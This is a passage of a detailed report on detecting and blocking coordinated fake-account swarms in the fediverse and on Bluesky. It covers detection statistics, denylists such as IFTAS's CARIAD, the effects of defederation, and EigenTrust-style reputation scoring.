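Pacheco and colleagues kept only the most similar 0.5% or 1% of pairs in three of their cases. This rule always returns some pairs, even on a network where everyone is honest. Methods that search for clusters have the same weakness. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) tested several of these methods on 26 labelled influence operations. The methods returned unusually dense groups even when they failed to recover the operation, so a tight cluster on a diagram is weak evidence by itself.

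A better approach is to estimate how similar two accounts would be by chance. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) randomize which accounts used which hashtags, while keeping each account's activity the same and each hashtag's popularity about the same. They generate 100,000 random versions and count how often a pair of accounts is at least as similar as in the real data.

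This matters most for busy accounts. In data from a Cuban operation, two accounts that had each used hashtags ten times typically had a chance similarity of about 0.2, compared with above 0.9 for two that had each used them 500 times. One quiet pair and one busy pair both scored about 0.74, so a fixed threshold of 0.7 would have linked both. However, fewer than 1% of the random versions made the quiet pair that similar, while more than 90% made the busy pair that similar.

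Silva and colleagues tested the method on nine real operations, with about 152,000 accounts before filtering. They measured success by the AUC, which is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen account from the operation above a randomly chosen ordinary one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The best version averaged about 0.75, but it scored 1.0 on a Venezuelan operation and 0.34 on an Iranian one, where reversing its ranking would have worked better. An investigator facing an unknown campaign can't tell in advance how well the method will work on it.

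Accounts that post little can also escape the comparison. Silva and colleagues included only accounts that had at least ten relevant posts and met other conditions, and only 124 of the 699 accounts in a Chinese operation qualified.

### Fans and activists

Accounts can behave more alike than chance would explain simply because their owners share an enthusiasm. Fans of the same singer repost the same announcements within minutes of one another and follow the same obscure accounts, and randomly shuffling the data would not reproduce that pattern.

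The largest group that Pacheco and colleagues found on one day before the 2018 midterms had 404 accounts, all tweeting through Backfire Trump, an app that sent President Trump a message whenever someone died from gun violence. If each account belonged to a real person who had chosen to install the app, the group was coordinated but contained no sockpuppets. The smallest groups that day were pairs, one of which advertised an online casino, so ranking groups by size would have put the gun-control campaigners at the top of the list and the casino accounts near the bottom.

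Most coordinated groups may be honest. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) examines coordinated groups on Twitter at the start of the 2023 war and finds that most of their activity was advocacy, solidarity or humanitarian organizing. Some groups looked more like influence operations, with almost no original posts and a lot of copied text, but heavy retweeting of the same accounts appeared in both kinds. A moderator who removed every coordinated group would have silenced mostly legitimate ones. Detecting coordination gives moderators a list of groups to examine, but they still have to find out whether the accounts are lying about who runs them.

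### Campaigns that reword, stagger and slow down

Researchers rarely know exactly which accounts belong to a real campaign, so they can't easily count how many a detector missed. Antonakaki and Ioannidis avoided this problem by making their own campaigns. They collected 1.07 million real messages from 195 public Telegram channels, which are feeds that their owners broadcast to subscribers. Most of the messages came from periods of fighting in Gaza and Iran in 2025.

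A language model then wrote posts for groups of 5, 10 or 20 invented channels. The researchers inserted the posts into their copy of the data and published nothing on Telegram. Each invented channel imitated the voice of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, along with one or four posts that pushed the campaign's fictional message. The researchers tried 20 kinds of campaign and generated each three times.

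| Detector looks for | Easy campaign | AUC | Harder campaign | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Channels copy one post | 1.00 | Each channel rewords it | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posts at the same moment | Channels post within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Posts with the same meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One vaguely worded post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

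A detector that looked for shared links also worked perfectly until the campaign stopped including them. Rewording, waiting and leaving out a link take an operator almost no effort.

Similar meaning was much harder to hide. The detector uses a model to convert each post into a list of numbers. Posts with similar meanings get similar lists, even when one is in English and the other in Russian. The detector found every campaign that posted its message four times a day, including those that used both languages.

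Despite scores of 0.87 to 0.94 on quiet campaigns, the detector would not help a moderator much. In these tests there were ten campaign channels to find, and on average no more than one was among the ten channels the detector ranked as most suspicious. Real channels that relayed the same news sources looked more alike than the campaign channels did.

Setting the detector to catch 80% of the hardest quiet campaign would also flag 16.6% of the real channels. The detector wrongly flagged 30% of the channels that the researchers classed as "alternative geopolitics", 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and no Israeli channels, though the data included only eight Israeli ones. A server that used such a detector without human review could remove one political community more than others because its members repeat the same sources.

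Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran campaigns inside a simulated Telegram, where a language model played 100 ordinary channels, and every detector failed. The meaning-based detector scored about 0.6 on a kind of campaign it had detected perfectly in the real data, mainly because the simulated channels already resembled one another about 40 times as much as the real ones did. This is a reason to distrust detector scores from fully simulated networks, good or bad. It also suggests that detection may get harder as more real people use language models to write their posts.

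Telegram channels do not follow one another or collect followers the way Mastodon accounts do, so the experiment could not test follows. Follows and likes may be harder to disguise than wording, because an operator who sells or fakes popularity has to point many accounts at the same target. The accounts can like many other things as cover, but the shared targets remain in the record. Agents that help one another leave a similar trace. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, the campaigners' re-sharing became more synchronized when they knew who their teammates were.

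### Language models as moderators

Moderators can use language models too. To try this, a University of Vienna thesis, *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Disinformation on Mastodon* (Khaialiev, 2025), collected 175,076 posts from the public timeline of mastodon.social, which includes posts from thousands of other servers. Sending all of them to a commercial model would be expensive for a volunteer, so Khaialiev first filtered them, keeping only posts with a hashtag from accounts that were less than 30 days old and had fewer than 1,000 followers and fewer than 100 posts. That left 566 posts, or 0.32%.

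Four language models then judged whether each post was suspicious or machine-written. All four agreed on 444 of the 566 posts. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.756. Three models flagged about 62% of the posts, while Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 82%.

Nobody knew which posts were really suspicious, so these figures measure only agreement between the models. As Khaialiev acknowledges, the models could make the same mistakes. The filter is a bigger problem for catching swarms. It selects new accounts with few followers, and most honest newcomers fit that description. It would also drop a Pravda account within a day if the account posted 200 times, and any swarm whose operators waited a month.

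Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, compared seven models' decisions with human decisions on real Bluesky posts. Bluesky's moderators had labelled some of the posts rude, intolerant or threatening, and the rest had no label. Three of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and each fits on a single consumer graphics card. These three caught 81% to 97% of the posts that people had judged to break the rules and correctly left alone 91% to 100% of the acceptable ones. The commercial models did about as well.

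A moderator of a small server could therefore check for abuse without paying an AI company or sending it users' posts. But the test involved checking each post separately for abuse, not looking for coordination, so a swarm that stays polite would pass.

### What a server can see

Pacheco and colleagues' method compares accounts across all their activity. A Mastodon server lacks most of the records this requires, because it receives posts and likes from other servers mainly when they involve its own users.

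Iannucci and colleagues derived a formula that gives a rough idea of the cost. Suppose $k$ accounts out of $n$ are coordinating, and let $\mu$ be how far the average score for a coordinating pair exceeds what chance would produce. A search through every possible group can detect the coordination in a very large network if

$$\mu > 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n/k)}{k-1}}$$

With 100 swarm accounts among 10,000, $\mu$ has to exceed about 0.43 for the swarm to be detectable. If one server sees only 5 of them among 500 accounts, the threshold rises to about 2.15, even though the swarm's share is the same. The accounts would have to act about five times as much alike for the server to detect them. Real servers would probably do worse, because checking every possible group takes far too long and faster methods can need a stronger signal.

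Looking at several behaviours together lowers the threshold. If $M$ behaviours are independent and equally revealing, it falls by a factor of $\sqrt{M}$, so using four halves it. Servers could also combine their records, which would increase $k$, but their users might not want them to.

Bluesky is far more open to investigators. *Like-legers op BlueSky* (2026), by Post-X Society, a Dutch group that looks for online influence campaigns, explains that anyone can read the network's live stream of activity, each account's full repository, and a log of when each account was created and which server hosts it.

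The group built a scanner that first looks for accounts that act within the same millisecond, ignoring what they post. It then downloads the repositories of any suspicious cluster and checks whether the accounts registered together, share targets or are connected to accounts that Bluesky has suspended. The group treats an account as highly suspicious only if at least two independent signs point to it.

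The scanner soon found 113 accounts that had never posted anything, so a text detector would have had nothing to analyze. All of them registered within the same 19 minutes on 6 July 2026. They liked the same 61 posts, and each followed between 75 and 114 accounts from a shared list of 115. Most of the posts were about Wolvesville, a phone game whose players can earn a badge by getting enough likes on Bluesky. Musicians and artists had also received likes from these accounts, so somebody was probably selling the likes.

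This case was easy because the operator made no effort to vary when the accounts registered or what they liked. A more careful operator would leave fewer signs, but outsiders could still look for them in Bluesky's public records. On Mastodon, nobody outside the individual servers can run the same search. Bluesky's public records leave out some useful evidence, such as the email and network addresses behind an account, which stay with the PDS that hosts it.

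### The Dutch trap server

Post-X Society's *BlueSky botnet buster* (2026) describes a PDS that the same group then set up with open registration, expecting people who run false accounts to use it. In two months, 223 false accounts registered, with names that combined a first name with random letters and digits, such as "claricejqg9351". About seven registered per week in early September and 53 per week in November.

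The accounts published no posts. They followed about 36 others on average, often the same ones, including a supposed expert in recovering hacked accounts and impersonators of a political commentator and a Texas senator. A few thousand followers make such an account look more trustworthy. Post-X Society has not established whether the people behind the followed accounts paid for the followers.

Bluesky had already banned 167 of the 223 accounts (75%), so its own systems were catching most of them. The trap revealed the other 56. It could also lead investigators to accounts on other servers that follow the same targets. However, it can only catch operators who choose that server, so it would miss a swarm whose operator avoids unfamiliar hosts. The accounts showed no sign of using a language model, so the experiment is better evidence about the market for fake followers than about swarms.

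A trap has one great advantage over a detector, which is that hardly any honest people are there for it to accuse by mistake.

### Why most flags can be wrong

On an ordinary server, honest accounts usually far outnumber false ones. Suppose 100 of a network's 10,000 accounts are false, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the honest accounts. It would flag 90 false accounts and 198 honest ones.

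| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False accounts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest accounts | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 288 flags (31%) are correct. If moderators suspended every flagged account, they would remove more than two honest people for each sockpuppet. Reviewing every flagged account for five minutes would take 24 hours. The detector would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1% of honest accounts for even half of its flags to be correct.

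This problem is often hard to see in test data because they contain so many false accounts. In one of the collections that Silva and colleagues used, accounts from an operation in the United Arab Emirates outnumbered ordinary accounts by about six to one after filtering. A detector that flagged every account in that collection would be right most of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to posts. Chou and colleagues looked at 4.3 million ordinary Bluesky posts and found that the company's moderators had labelled only 33 as threats. A model that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless posts would raise about 43,000 false alarms. Some of those posts might be real threats that nobody had reported, but a volunteer would still have to read all of them.

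A second, independent check can make the flags much more accurate. Suppose moderators run another detector with the same error rates on the 288 flagged accounts. It would flag about 81 of the 90 false accounts and only four of the 198 honest ones, so 95% of the remaining flags would be right. Post-X Society requires two signs to agree for this reason. The rule works less well when the signs have a common cause. Fans who follow the same singer also tend to like the same posts at the same time, so a group of them could fail both checks.

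The 14 mistakes that IFTAS reported among 2,140 suspected Pravda accounts look much better than this. IFTAS calls the figure its false positive rate. Statisticians normally use that term for the share of honest accounts that a detector flags, which is 2% in the example above. The IFTAS figure is the share of flagged accounts that turned out to be honest:

$$\frac{14}{2{,}140} \approx 0.65\%$$

The matching figure for the example is $198/288$, or 69%, so IFTAS's list is far more accurate. But its 0.65% can't be compared with the detector's 2%, which is the share of honest accounts wrongly flagged. That share can't be calculated for IFTAS's list because IFTAS hasn't published how many honest accounts it examined.

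The count of 14 may also be too low. IFTAS asks the servers it notifies to reply if they think it has misidentified an account, and nobody on an abandoned server is likely to answer. The Pravda accounts repeat themselves a lot, so the same investigators would probably make more mistakes with a more varied swarm. The figure also doesn't measure how many accounts IFTAS missed, so it would still be 14 out of 2,140 if the operation had 20,000 accounts.

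## Blocking servers and sharing denylists

Only the administrators of an account's home server can close it, even if a denylist correctly identifies it as false. If they refuse or never read the report, administrators of other servers can only block the false accounts one at a time or stop exchanging posts with the whole server, which also cuts off contact with every honest person on it.

### From one account to a whole server

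Any user can block an account or a server for themselves, and Hachyderm (2024) points out that this changes nothing for anyone else. A moderator's decision applies to everyone on the moderator's own server. Mastodon offers moderators these measures:

| Measure | Effect on the moderator's server | Existing follows |
|---|---|---|
| Limit an account | Only its followers see its posts, though others can still search for it | Stay |
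| Suspend an account | The account and its posts disappear | End |
| Reject a server's media | Text arrives without pictures, avatars or custom emojis | Stay |
| Limit a server | Same as limiting every account on it, including future ones | Stay |
| Suspend a server (defederation) | No posts arrive | End |
| Accept only approved servers | Posts arrive only from servers on the administrator's list | Only those with approved servers keep working |

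When a limited account tries to follow someone, that person has to approve the request. Mastodon also filters notifications from limited accounts unless the user changes the setting. Limiting therefore works well against strangers who mention people in bulk. It does less against a sockpuppet that has gained followers over time, because those followers still see its posts.

If b.example defederates a.example, Mastodon deletes every follow between the two servers and does not restore them if b.example's administrator later lifts the block. Ben and Alice would have to notice the loss and follow each other again. According to Fedi.Tips' *How to block (defederate) a server on Mastodon*, a block also covers all subdomains of the blocked domain. The owner of a spam server therefore can't evade it by adding a prefix to the server's address, but can by buying another domain for a few dollars.

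In the strictest mode, b.example refuses every server its administrator has not approved. Mastodon intends this mode for networks such as those of universities and companies, and warns that it "effectively creates a data silo". It would block a swarm based on unapproved servers, but it would also block most of the fediverse, and false accounts could still reach b.example by registering on an approved server.

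### What a blocked server can still read

Defederation mainly stops posts from coming in. By default, users of a blocked server can still view public posts from the server that blocked it. A swarm's operator could therefore keep studying a community's arguments and slang after losing the ability to post there.

An administrator can restrict this reading with a setting called authorized fetch. The server then sends the machine-readable version of a post only in reply to a signed request, and it can refuse requests from servers it has blocked. The setting uses more computing power because the server can no longer store one copy and send it to everyone. It also leaves more gaps in conversation threads and causes problems with some other fediverse software. Even with the setting on, a program can copy the text from each public post's ordinary web page, and the operator can read the posts through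 an account on any server that isn't blocked.

### Cutting off a host on Bluesky

On the AT Protocol, relays and app views, rather than the servers that host accounts, carry out the equivalent of defederation. A relay can stop collecting posts from a PDS, or an app view can leave that PDS's accounts out of its index. Most people use Bluesky's official app, so a single decision by the company has a wide effect. To match it on the fediverse, thousands of administrators would each have to make the same decision. Other relays and app views can still carry the accounts, but few people would see them.

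A mistaken block on Bluesky is easier to recover from than a mistaken defederation. The accounts on the excluded PDS could still read everything, since the network's stream and repositories are public. Bluesky accounts can also move between hosts, so an honest user could reappear on another PDS with the same followers. A sockpuppet could do the same if its operator thought the followers were worth the effort.

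### How administrators learn which servers to block

A new Mastodon server starts with no blocks and can exchange posts with thousands of servers its administrator has never heard of. IFTAS reports that hate speech, illegal content and spam have overwhelmed some new servers. Administrators of new servers need to learn from others which servers to avoid.

The quickest way to share reports about servers is the hashtag #FediBlock, which the artist Marcia X created so that people could publicly report servers that had caused them trouble. Anyone can report a server for any reason, and nobody is responsible for hearing appeals or withdrawing false reports. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed eleven Mastodon moderators and one experienced writer on the fediverse for *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media*, and four of the twelve said they followed the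 hashtag. Moderators who see a report may look at the server's rules and public posts, or wait to see whether its administrator responds to complaints.

A denylist saves administrators some of this work. Its maintainer publishes a file of servers to block, which other administrators import. Many maintainers look for agreement among several sources, so that one person's grudge isn't enough to put a server on the list. Seirdy's Tier-0 list, for example, requires a server to appear on at least 15 of 27 other lists. Zhang and colleagues found that Seirdy does not reveal which lists those are, so outsiders can't check whether their maintainers made their decisions independently.

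### CARIAD's 51% threshold

IFTAS's CARIAD list is also based on agreement among servers. A draft specification, IFTAS's *CARIAD* (2024), expands the name as "Consensus Aggregated Retractable IFTAS Allowlist Denylist". IFTAS monitors the blocklists of a selection of large Mastodon servers. To be one of these sources, a server must have operated for at least six months, already block some other servers and not be on an IFTAS denylist itself. Each source counts equally, whatever its size.

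A server becomes eligible for the denylist when at least 51% of the sources block it, and IFTAS reviews it before adding it. IFTAS recommends whichever measure most of the sources chose for that server. Its reviewers also compile a Do Not Interact list by hand, and according to IFTAS's *CARIAD Denylist*, the denylist includes every server on it, regardless of how many sources block that server.

Requiring more than half the sources to agree on a block is a demanding rule. When IFTAS wrote its policy, fewer than 10% of all the blocks it observed met that threshold, and no server was on every source's list. The threshold protects servers that have merely annoyed a few administrators, but it also delays the listing of new threats.

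An entry stays on the denylist as long as enough sources keep their blocks. To appeal, someone must write in English from an email address at the listed domain and show that the problem has been resolved. IFTAS usually answers within three business days and charges nothing.

Agreement is weaker evidence if the sources copy one another. Suppose 11 of 20 sources block a server, enough to put it on the list, and the other nine then import the list. Agreement rises to 100% although nobody has examined the server again. If five of the original 11 later change their minds, 15 blocks remain and the server stays on the list. IFTAS acknowledges that copying could push agreement on some entries towards 100% and says it will watch for this.

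IFTAS warns that the list's sources are mostly in North America, Western Europe and Southeast Asia, which biases the list towards white and global-north views, and that the list does not protect LGBTQ people or other marginalized groups. Large servers tend to avoid blocking because they value their connections, but they are more willing to block a small server with few accounts. An obscure server may therefore get onto the list for behaviour that administrators would tolerate from a popular one.

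IFTAS's *Deprecation Notice CARIAD Domain Observatory Transition* (2026) announced in July that the website supplying CARIAD data was closing. IFTAS called the service broken and told administrators to stop using it at once. It replaced the service with separate files for servers that at least 51%, 66% or 80% of the sources block. With 20 sources, these thresholds would require 11, 14 and 16 blocks. Administrators wary of blocking too many servers can now choose the 80% file. IFTAS also introduced an Omnibus file, which combines the 51% file with IFTAS's two hand-reviewed lists. In September, IFTAS gave administrators until the end of the month to redirect automated jobs that still used the old CARIAD file.

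Corrections also have to reach everyone who has imported a list. An administrator who imported one may not notice that an entry was later removed. FediMod's *FIRES* is a protocol for distributing moderation recommendations as they change, and it lets each administrator decide whether to follow them.

### The list of abandoned servers

In November 2025, as the number of Pravda accounts kept growing, IFTAS stopped updating its daily account tracker and concentrated on finding and listing servers that nobody was looking after. There were far fewer of these servers than accounts, and blocking one could deal with all the false accounts on it, including any that registered later.

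IFTAS's *Abandoned and Unmanaged Domain (AUD) Denylist* covers three kinds of server: those that exist only to send spam, those that have clearly been abandoned but still let people register, and those whose owner chooses not to delete known spam accounts after someone reports them.

Before listing a server, IFTAS reports the spam accounts to it and waits seven days. It then contacts the administrator on the network, waits another week, tries email if it can find an address, and waits a third week. A reviewer then considers the server for the list. The whole process takes at least 22 days, though IFTAS may move faster if the server publishes no contact details. IFTAS may recommend limiting a server that real people still use, and defederating one that mostly carries posts from bots.

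Three weeks is a reasonable time to let a volunteer return from holiday, but it is too slow for attacks such as the Discord spam of February 2024, which lasted less than a week. The list suits long campaigns such as the Pravda operation, whose accounts may stay on a neglected server for months.

IFTAS says it is highly unlikely to retract an entry. Administrators can appeal in English for free, but they must write from an email address that their server publicly lists. This stops a spammer from appealing on behalf of someone else's server. It also prevents ordinary users from appealing, even if they are the only people left on an abandoned server.

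If a Mastodon server has open registration and nobody with moderation powers has been active for a week, the software now automatically starts requiring approval for new accounts. Like the change to closed registration, this began with version 4.2.8, so servers running older software lack it. The software also counts an owner as active if they use their account from a phone app, even if they never look at a report. False accounts that registered earlier can continue to post.

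Few administrators seem to have acted on the list. In an undated comment below its advisory, IFTAS estimated that about 40% of the known Pravda accounts were still online, and said that about 5% of servers had blocked the unmanaged servers that these accounts dominated. A reader had asked how a decentralized system would respond to such attacks, and IFTAS answered, "Not very well". The advisory appeared in autumn 2025 and was last updated on 17 April 2026, so both figures may be well out of date. If the servers that blocked were large, they could also have protected much more than 5% of users.

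### What happens after a block

Administrators may hesitate to defederate because they expect their own users to lose friends and drift away. Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw (2024), in *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity*, tested this with 214 defederations from 2021 and 2022. They looked at people who had replied to someone on the other server before the block, 258 on blocked servers and 150 on blocking ones. They matched each account with a similar unaffected one and compared how posting changed in the affected accounts and their matches, so that a general decline in activity would not look like a result of the block.

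People on the blocked servers posted about a fifth less after the block. Using a model, the researchers estimated that a typical account there wrote 24.9 posts a week just before the block and 19.6 just after, while its matched counterpart wrote 22.8 in that later period. They found no effect on how much people posted on the blocking servers. They also scored the posts with Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how likely people are to find a text rude or disrespectful, and found no detectable change on either group of servers.

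These results suggest that a blocking server usually loses few posts after one defederation, but they are less informative about swarms. The study covered active accounts that took part in conversations and excluded any that blocks had affected on more than one day, so it provides little evidence about servers that many others block. People may also post less when they lose an audience, whereas a program will not post less out of discouragement.

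The harm to honest people on the blocked server is harder to measure. *Exploring Content Moderation in the Decentralised Web* (Hassan, Raman and colleagues, 2021) uses data collected from 1,298 servers running Pleroma, another fediverse program, between December 2020 and April 2021. Only 15.5% of Pleroma servers had been rejected outright by at least one other server, but these hosted 86.2% of the users.

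The researchers then used Perspective to score posts by 1,620 people on the rejected servers for toxicity, profanity and sexual content. They counted a person as harmful if their posts averaged at least 0.8 out of 1 on any of the three. By this test, 95.8% were not harmful.

That figure probably exaggerates how many were innocent. Someone who sends one threat that scores 0.95 and nine friendly posts that score 0.1 has an average of

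$$\frac{0.95 + 9 \times 0.1}{10} \approx 0.19$$

and counts as harmless. Perspective also can't judge pictures, which were the main problem on some of the servers. With a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.8, the harmless share was still 86.4%, but this doesn't solve either problem. The 1,620 people were also less than 2% of all users on rejected servers, because many posts were not publicly available.

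A rejection by one server also does limited harm, and most of these servers had each been rejected by fewer than ten others. The study is still good evidence that blocking a server affects many people who did nothing to cause it. The proportion of such people could be even higher on servers with false accounts, since a few sockpuppets can hide among thousands of members.

### Blocking across the whole network

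Arregui-García, La Cava and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effects of Decentralized Moderation on Network Robustness and Information Diffusion*, examined the combined effect of these separate decisions. They combined a snapshot of who followed whom on 5,413 Mastodon servers with daily records of blocks from August 2023 to July 2024. On an average day, about 45,000 blocks were in place between these servers. Over the year, 932 servers blocked at least one other, and 4,848 were blocked by at least one.

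About 90% of the servers had been blocked at least once, so a single block is very weak evidence that a server is bad. This is a good argument for thresholds like CARIAD's.

The pattern of follows and blocks was stable even though the servers involved kept changing. From one day to the next, 98.6% of pairs of servers kept the same relationship. Some of this stability comes from the method, because the researchers had only one snapshot of follows and treated it as fixed for the whole year. But the distribution of blocks, which they tracked daily, was also fairly stable over a few weeks. They did not test robustness against an attacker who moves accounts in response to blocks.

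The researchers then simulated how information spreads within and between two groups: servers that issued blocks and servers that only received them. Within a group, a server could pass information to any server it was connected to. A server accepted information from the other group only if a large enough share of its neighbours already had it. When the simulation made spread within groups easiest, information that started among the blocking servers reached about 96% of them, while information that started in the other group reached about 80% of that group. The blocking servers were also better at spreading information to the other group. When the researchers replaced every block with an open connection, information spread further overall.

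The simulation supports the common-sense view that blocks contain what heavily blocked servers publish. However, it included no false accounts, and it treated each server as a single unit that either had the information or didn't. If its results carry over to swarms, they suggest that a swarm's operator would do best to place accounts on actively moderated servers, because those servers are well connected and information from them travels further.

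### Three servers with false accounts

Suppose the administrator of b.example learns that an abandoned server hosts 300 false accounts and ten real people. Defederating the server removes all 300 from b.example and blocks any that register there later. Few of b.example's users are likely to know the ten real people, and limiting the server first would give those ten time to move. The Abandoned and Unmanaged Domain list works best in cases like this. The operator of the false accounts can move to another neglected server, but has to register new accounts and build up their follows again. If most administrators used the list, operators would also run out of neglected servers and have to sign up on servers where someone reads the applications.

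The second server has 5,000 real users and five false ones. Defederating it would cut off 1,000 real people for each false account. The administrator should suspend the five accounts locally and report them to the server that hosts them. If its moderators close them, every other server benefits too. Mastodon's *Moderation Decisions and Appeals*, which covers the two servers run by the organization behind Mastodon, similarly allows defederation when "the server itself is the source of the problem", for example because of a pattern of harmful behaviour.

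The decision is harder if the moderators ignore or disagree with the report. IFTAS says that servers which don't remove suspected Pravda accounts after a notice may go on its list. Applied strictly, this rule could put a server with 5,000 people on a denylist because of five accounts. IFTAS may recommend limiting such a server instead of defederating it, which would preserve existing follows. But limiting would still hide the 5,000 people from anyone who doesn't already follow them, and suspending the five accounts would be just as effective against them.

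The third server is as big as mastodon.social and has perhaps a thousand false accounts. Two of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed wanted to block large servers like this because they thought the moderation was poor, but doing so would have cut their users off from a huge number of people. Mastodon.social would lose little if a small server defederated it, so the threat of a block gives its owners little reason to improve.

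Even a large server can be widely blocked. Threads, the social network owned by Meta, is on the CARIAD list because so many administrators have defederated it. IFTAS warns anyone who wants to exchange posts with Threads to make an exception before importing the list. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 169 servers gave public reasons for their blocks, and 40 of them mentioned Facebook or Meta. These administrators were presumably objecting to the company, and some may have blocked Threads before their users had any friends there. Blocking a server does much more harm when users have been talking to people on it for years.

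### Why a thinly spread swarm escapes

An operator can exploit these differences by choosing where to register. Suppose a swarm has 1,000 accounts. If they are all on three abandoned servers that have 30 real users between them, three blocks remove the whole swarm and cut off 30 people. If the operator instead places five accounts on each of 200 well-run servers with 5,000 real users, removing the swarm by defederation takes 200 blocks and cuts off

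$$200 \times 5{,}000 = 1{,}000{,}000$$

people. No sensible administrator would do this.

Denylists built on agreement would not include these servers either. For CARIAD to list one, the administrators of more than half of its sources would have to decide that five false accounts justified losing contact with 5,000 people, and most would never notice the accounts. The swarm would therefore be unaffected even if every administrator used every denylist.

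The Pravda operation already spreads its accounts this way to some extent, though it also relies heavily on neglected servers. Blocking those servers is still worthwhile because it forces the operator onto servers where somebody can find and close the accounts. After that, blocking whole servers helps little, and defenders have to deal with individual accounts.

### Punishment by association

Critics object that denylists punish people for sharing a server with someone else. Hassan and colleagues describe users "rejected by association". Most of these users can do little about it, because they don't control who else registers. They may not even know their server is blocked, since Mastodon servers don't generally tell them about the block or the reason for it. One moderator told Zhang and colleagues that he did not want to use "someone else's moral judgment" to block a whole community, and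 he thought some blocks were arbitrary, such as those based on a server's language.

People can also abuse denylists to attack servers they dislike. Another moderator described how right-wing users on other social networks mass-report queer people until an automatic system bans them, and worried that something similar could happen to servers. A swarm would make this easier because it can post many seemingly independent complaints under #FediBlock. The swarm's operator could also plant fake accounts on a server they dislike and then report them. CARIAD's threshold and IFTAS's reviews offer some protection against this, but #FediBlock has no similar safeguard.

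The main reply is that servers have freedom of association. Administrators don't have to accept users from other servers, just as a club doesn't have to admit every visitor. A blocked server stays online, and its users can still talk to one another and to people on any server that accepts them. IFTAS calls blocking known sources of harm "a legitimate and essential safety practice" and argues that the network's future depends on "consent-based federation", in which administrators and users control whom they connect with. A group that faces constant harassment may run its own server so that it can refuse contact.

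Supporters add that mistakes are easy to correct. One person interviewed by Zhang and colleagues said that a wrong block was "not the end of the world", because someone would complain and the administrator could look again. The interviewee thought that people losing touch for a while was much less risky than letting in harassment. This is too optimistic about Mastodon, where lifting a block doesn't restore the follows it deleted. Moving to another server doesn't fully solve the problem. Mastodon users can normally take their followers with them, but a server that has defederated their old one has already deleted those follows and won't accept the notice that they have moved.

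Freedom of association is a strong defence for an administrator who looks at a server and decides to block it. The defence is weaker when hundreds of administrators import the same denylist without reading it, because its maintainer then has more power over other people's connections than any single administrator has. Someone on a widely used denylist may lose access to most of the network, rather than to one server.

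A maintainer with that much influence should give reasons, hear appeals and make sure corrections reach everyone who uses the list. But of the 1,807 Mastodon servers with at least ten active users that Zhang and colleagues examined, only 364 published the list of servers they blocked, and fewer than half of those gave any reasons. IFTAS tells administrators to find out what values lie behind a list before they import it and to review it regularly. But denylists are most useful to the administrators who are least able to do this. The owner of one small server told Zhang and colleagues that he relied on automatic updates because "we don't have time".

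## Reputation systems and trust graphs

When a swarm is spread thinly over well-run servers, administrators have to judge its accounts one at a time. Reputation systems do this by looking at who trusts each account. An operator can create a thousand accounts in an afternoon. But *Distributed Computing Column 43*, which introduces a tutorial by the computer scientist Haifeng Yu, explains that it is hard to get many honest users to befriend all of them.

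A trust graph is a map of accounts and the links between them, such as follows, friendships or ratings. A link from an honest account to a false one is called an attack edge. Most methods below assume attack edges are scarce.

### EigenTrust

The best-known reputation formula comes from file-sharing networks, where strangers often supplied corrupted or infected files. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003), each participant $i$ counts its good downloads from participant $j$ and subtracts the bad ones. Negative totals become zero. Then $i$ divides each total by the sum of all its totals, which gives $c_{ij}$, the share of its trust that goes to $j$. Each participant's shares add up to 1, so a false account can't gain influence by giving its friends enormous ratings. On a social network, a follow could take the place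 of a good download.

The system also needs a few accounts that it trusts from the start, such as those of its designers. It calculates everyone's score by repeating

$$\mathbf{t}^{(k+1)} = (1-a)\,C^{T}\mathbf{t}^{(k)} + a\,\mathbf{p}$$

until the numbers settle. Here $\mathbf{t}$ is the list of scores, $C$ is the table of trust shares, $\mathbf{p}$ divides one unit of trust among the pre-trusted accounts, and $a$ is the restart weight. Imagine a visitor who moves from account to account, choosing each next step according to the current account's trust shares. At every step there is a chance $a$ that the visitor jumps back to a pre-trusted account. An account's score is the share of time the visitor spends there.

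Suppose $a$ is 0.2 and A is the only pre-trusted account. A trusts only B. B splits its trust equally between A and a false account, S1. S1 and a second false account, S2, trust only each other. The final scores satisfy

$$\begin{aligned}
t_A &= 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5\,t_B \approx 0.29\\
t_B &= 0.8\,t_A \approx 0.24\\
t_{S1} &= 0.8\,(0.5\,t_B + t_{S2}) \approx 0.26\\
t_{S2} &= 0.8\,t_{S1} \approx 0.21
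\end{aligned}$$

B's one mistake gives the false pair 47% of all the trust, and S1 scores higher than B.

The operator can't increase this share by adding accounts behind S1. Let $F$ be the combined score of all the false accounts, however many there are. At each step they receive $0.8 \times 0.5\,t_B$ from B and keep at most 80% of what they already had, because the rest returns to A. Therefore

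$$F = 0.4\,t_B + 0.8F, \qquad\text{so}\qquad F = 2\,t_B \approx 0.47$$

The number of false accounts does not appear in the equation. A thousand of them would share the same 47%, or about 0.05% each. To get a larger total share, the operator has to persuade B to trust the false accounts more, or find another honest account that will trust them.

This limit applies to total trust, not the number of accounts. If an app shows replies from everyone who scores at least 0.001, the operator can divide the 0.47 among as many as 470 accounts and all their replies will appear. A higher threshold would reduce that number but would also hide replies from more honest people.

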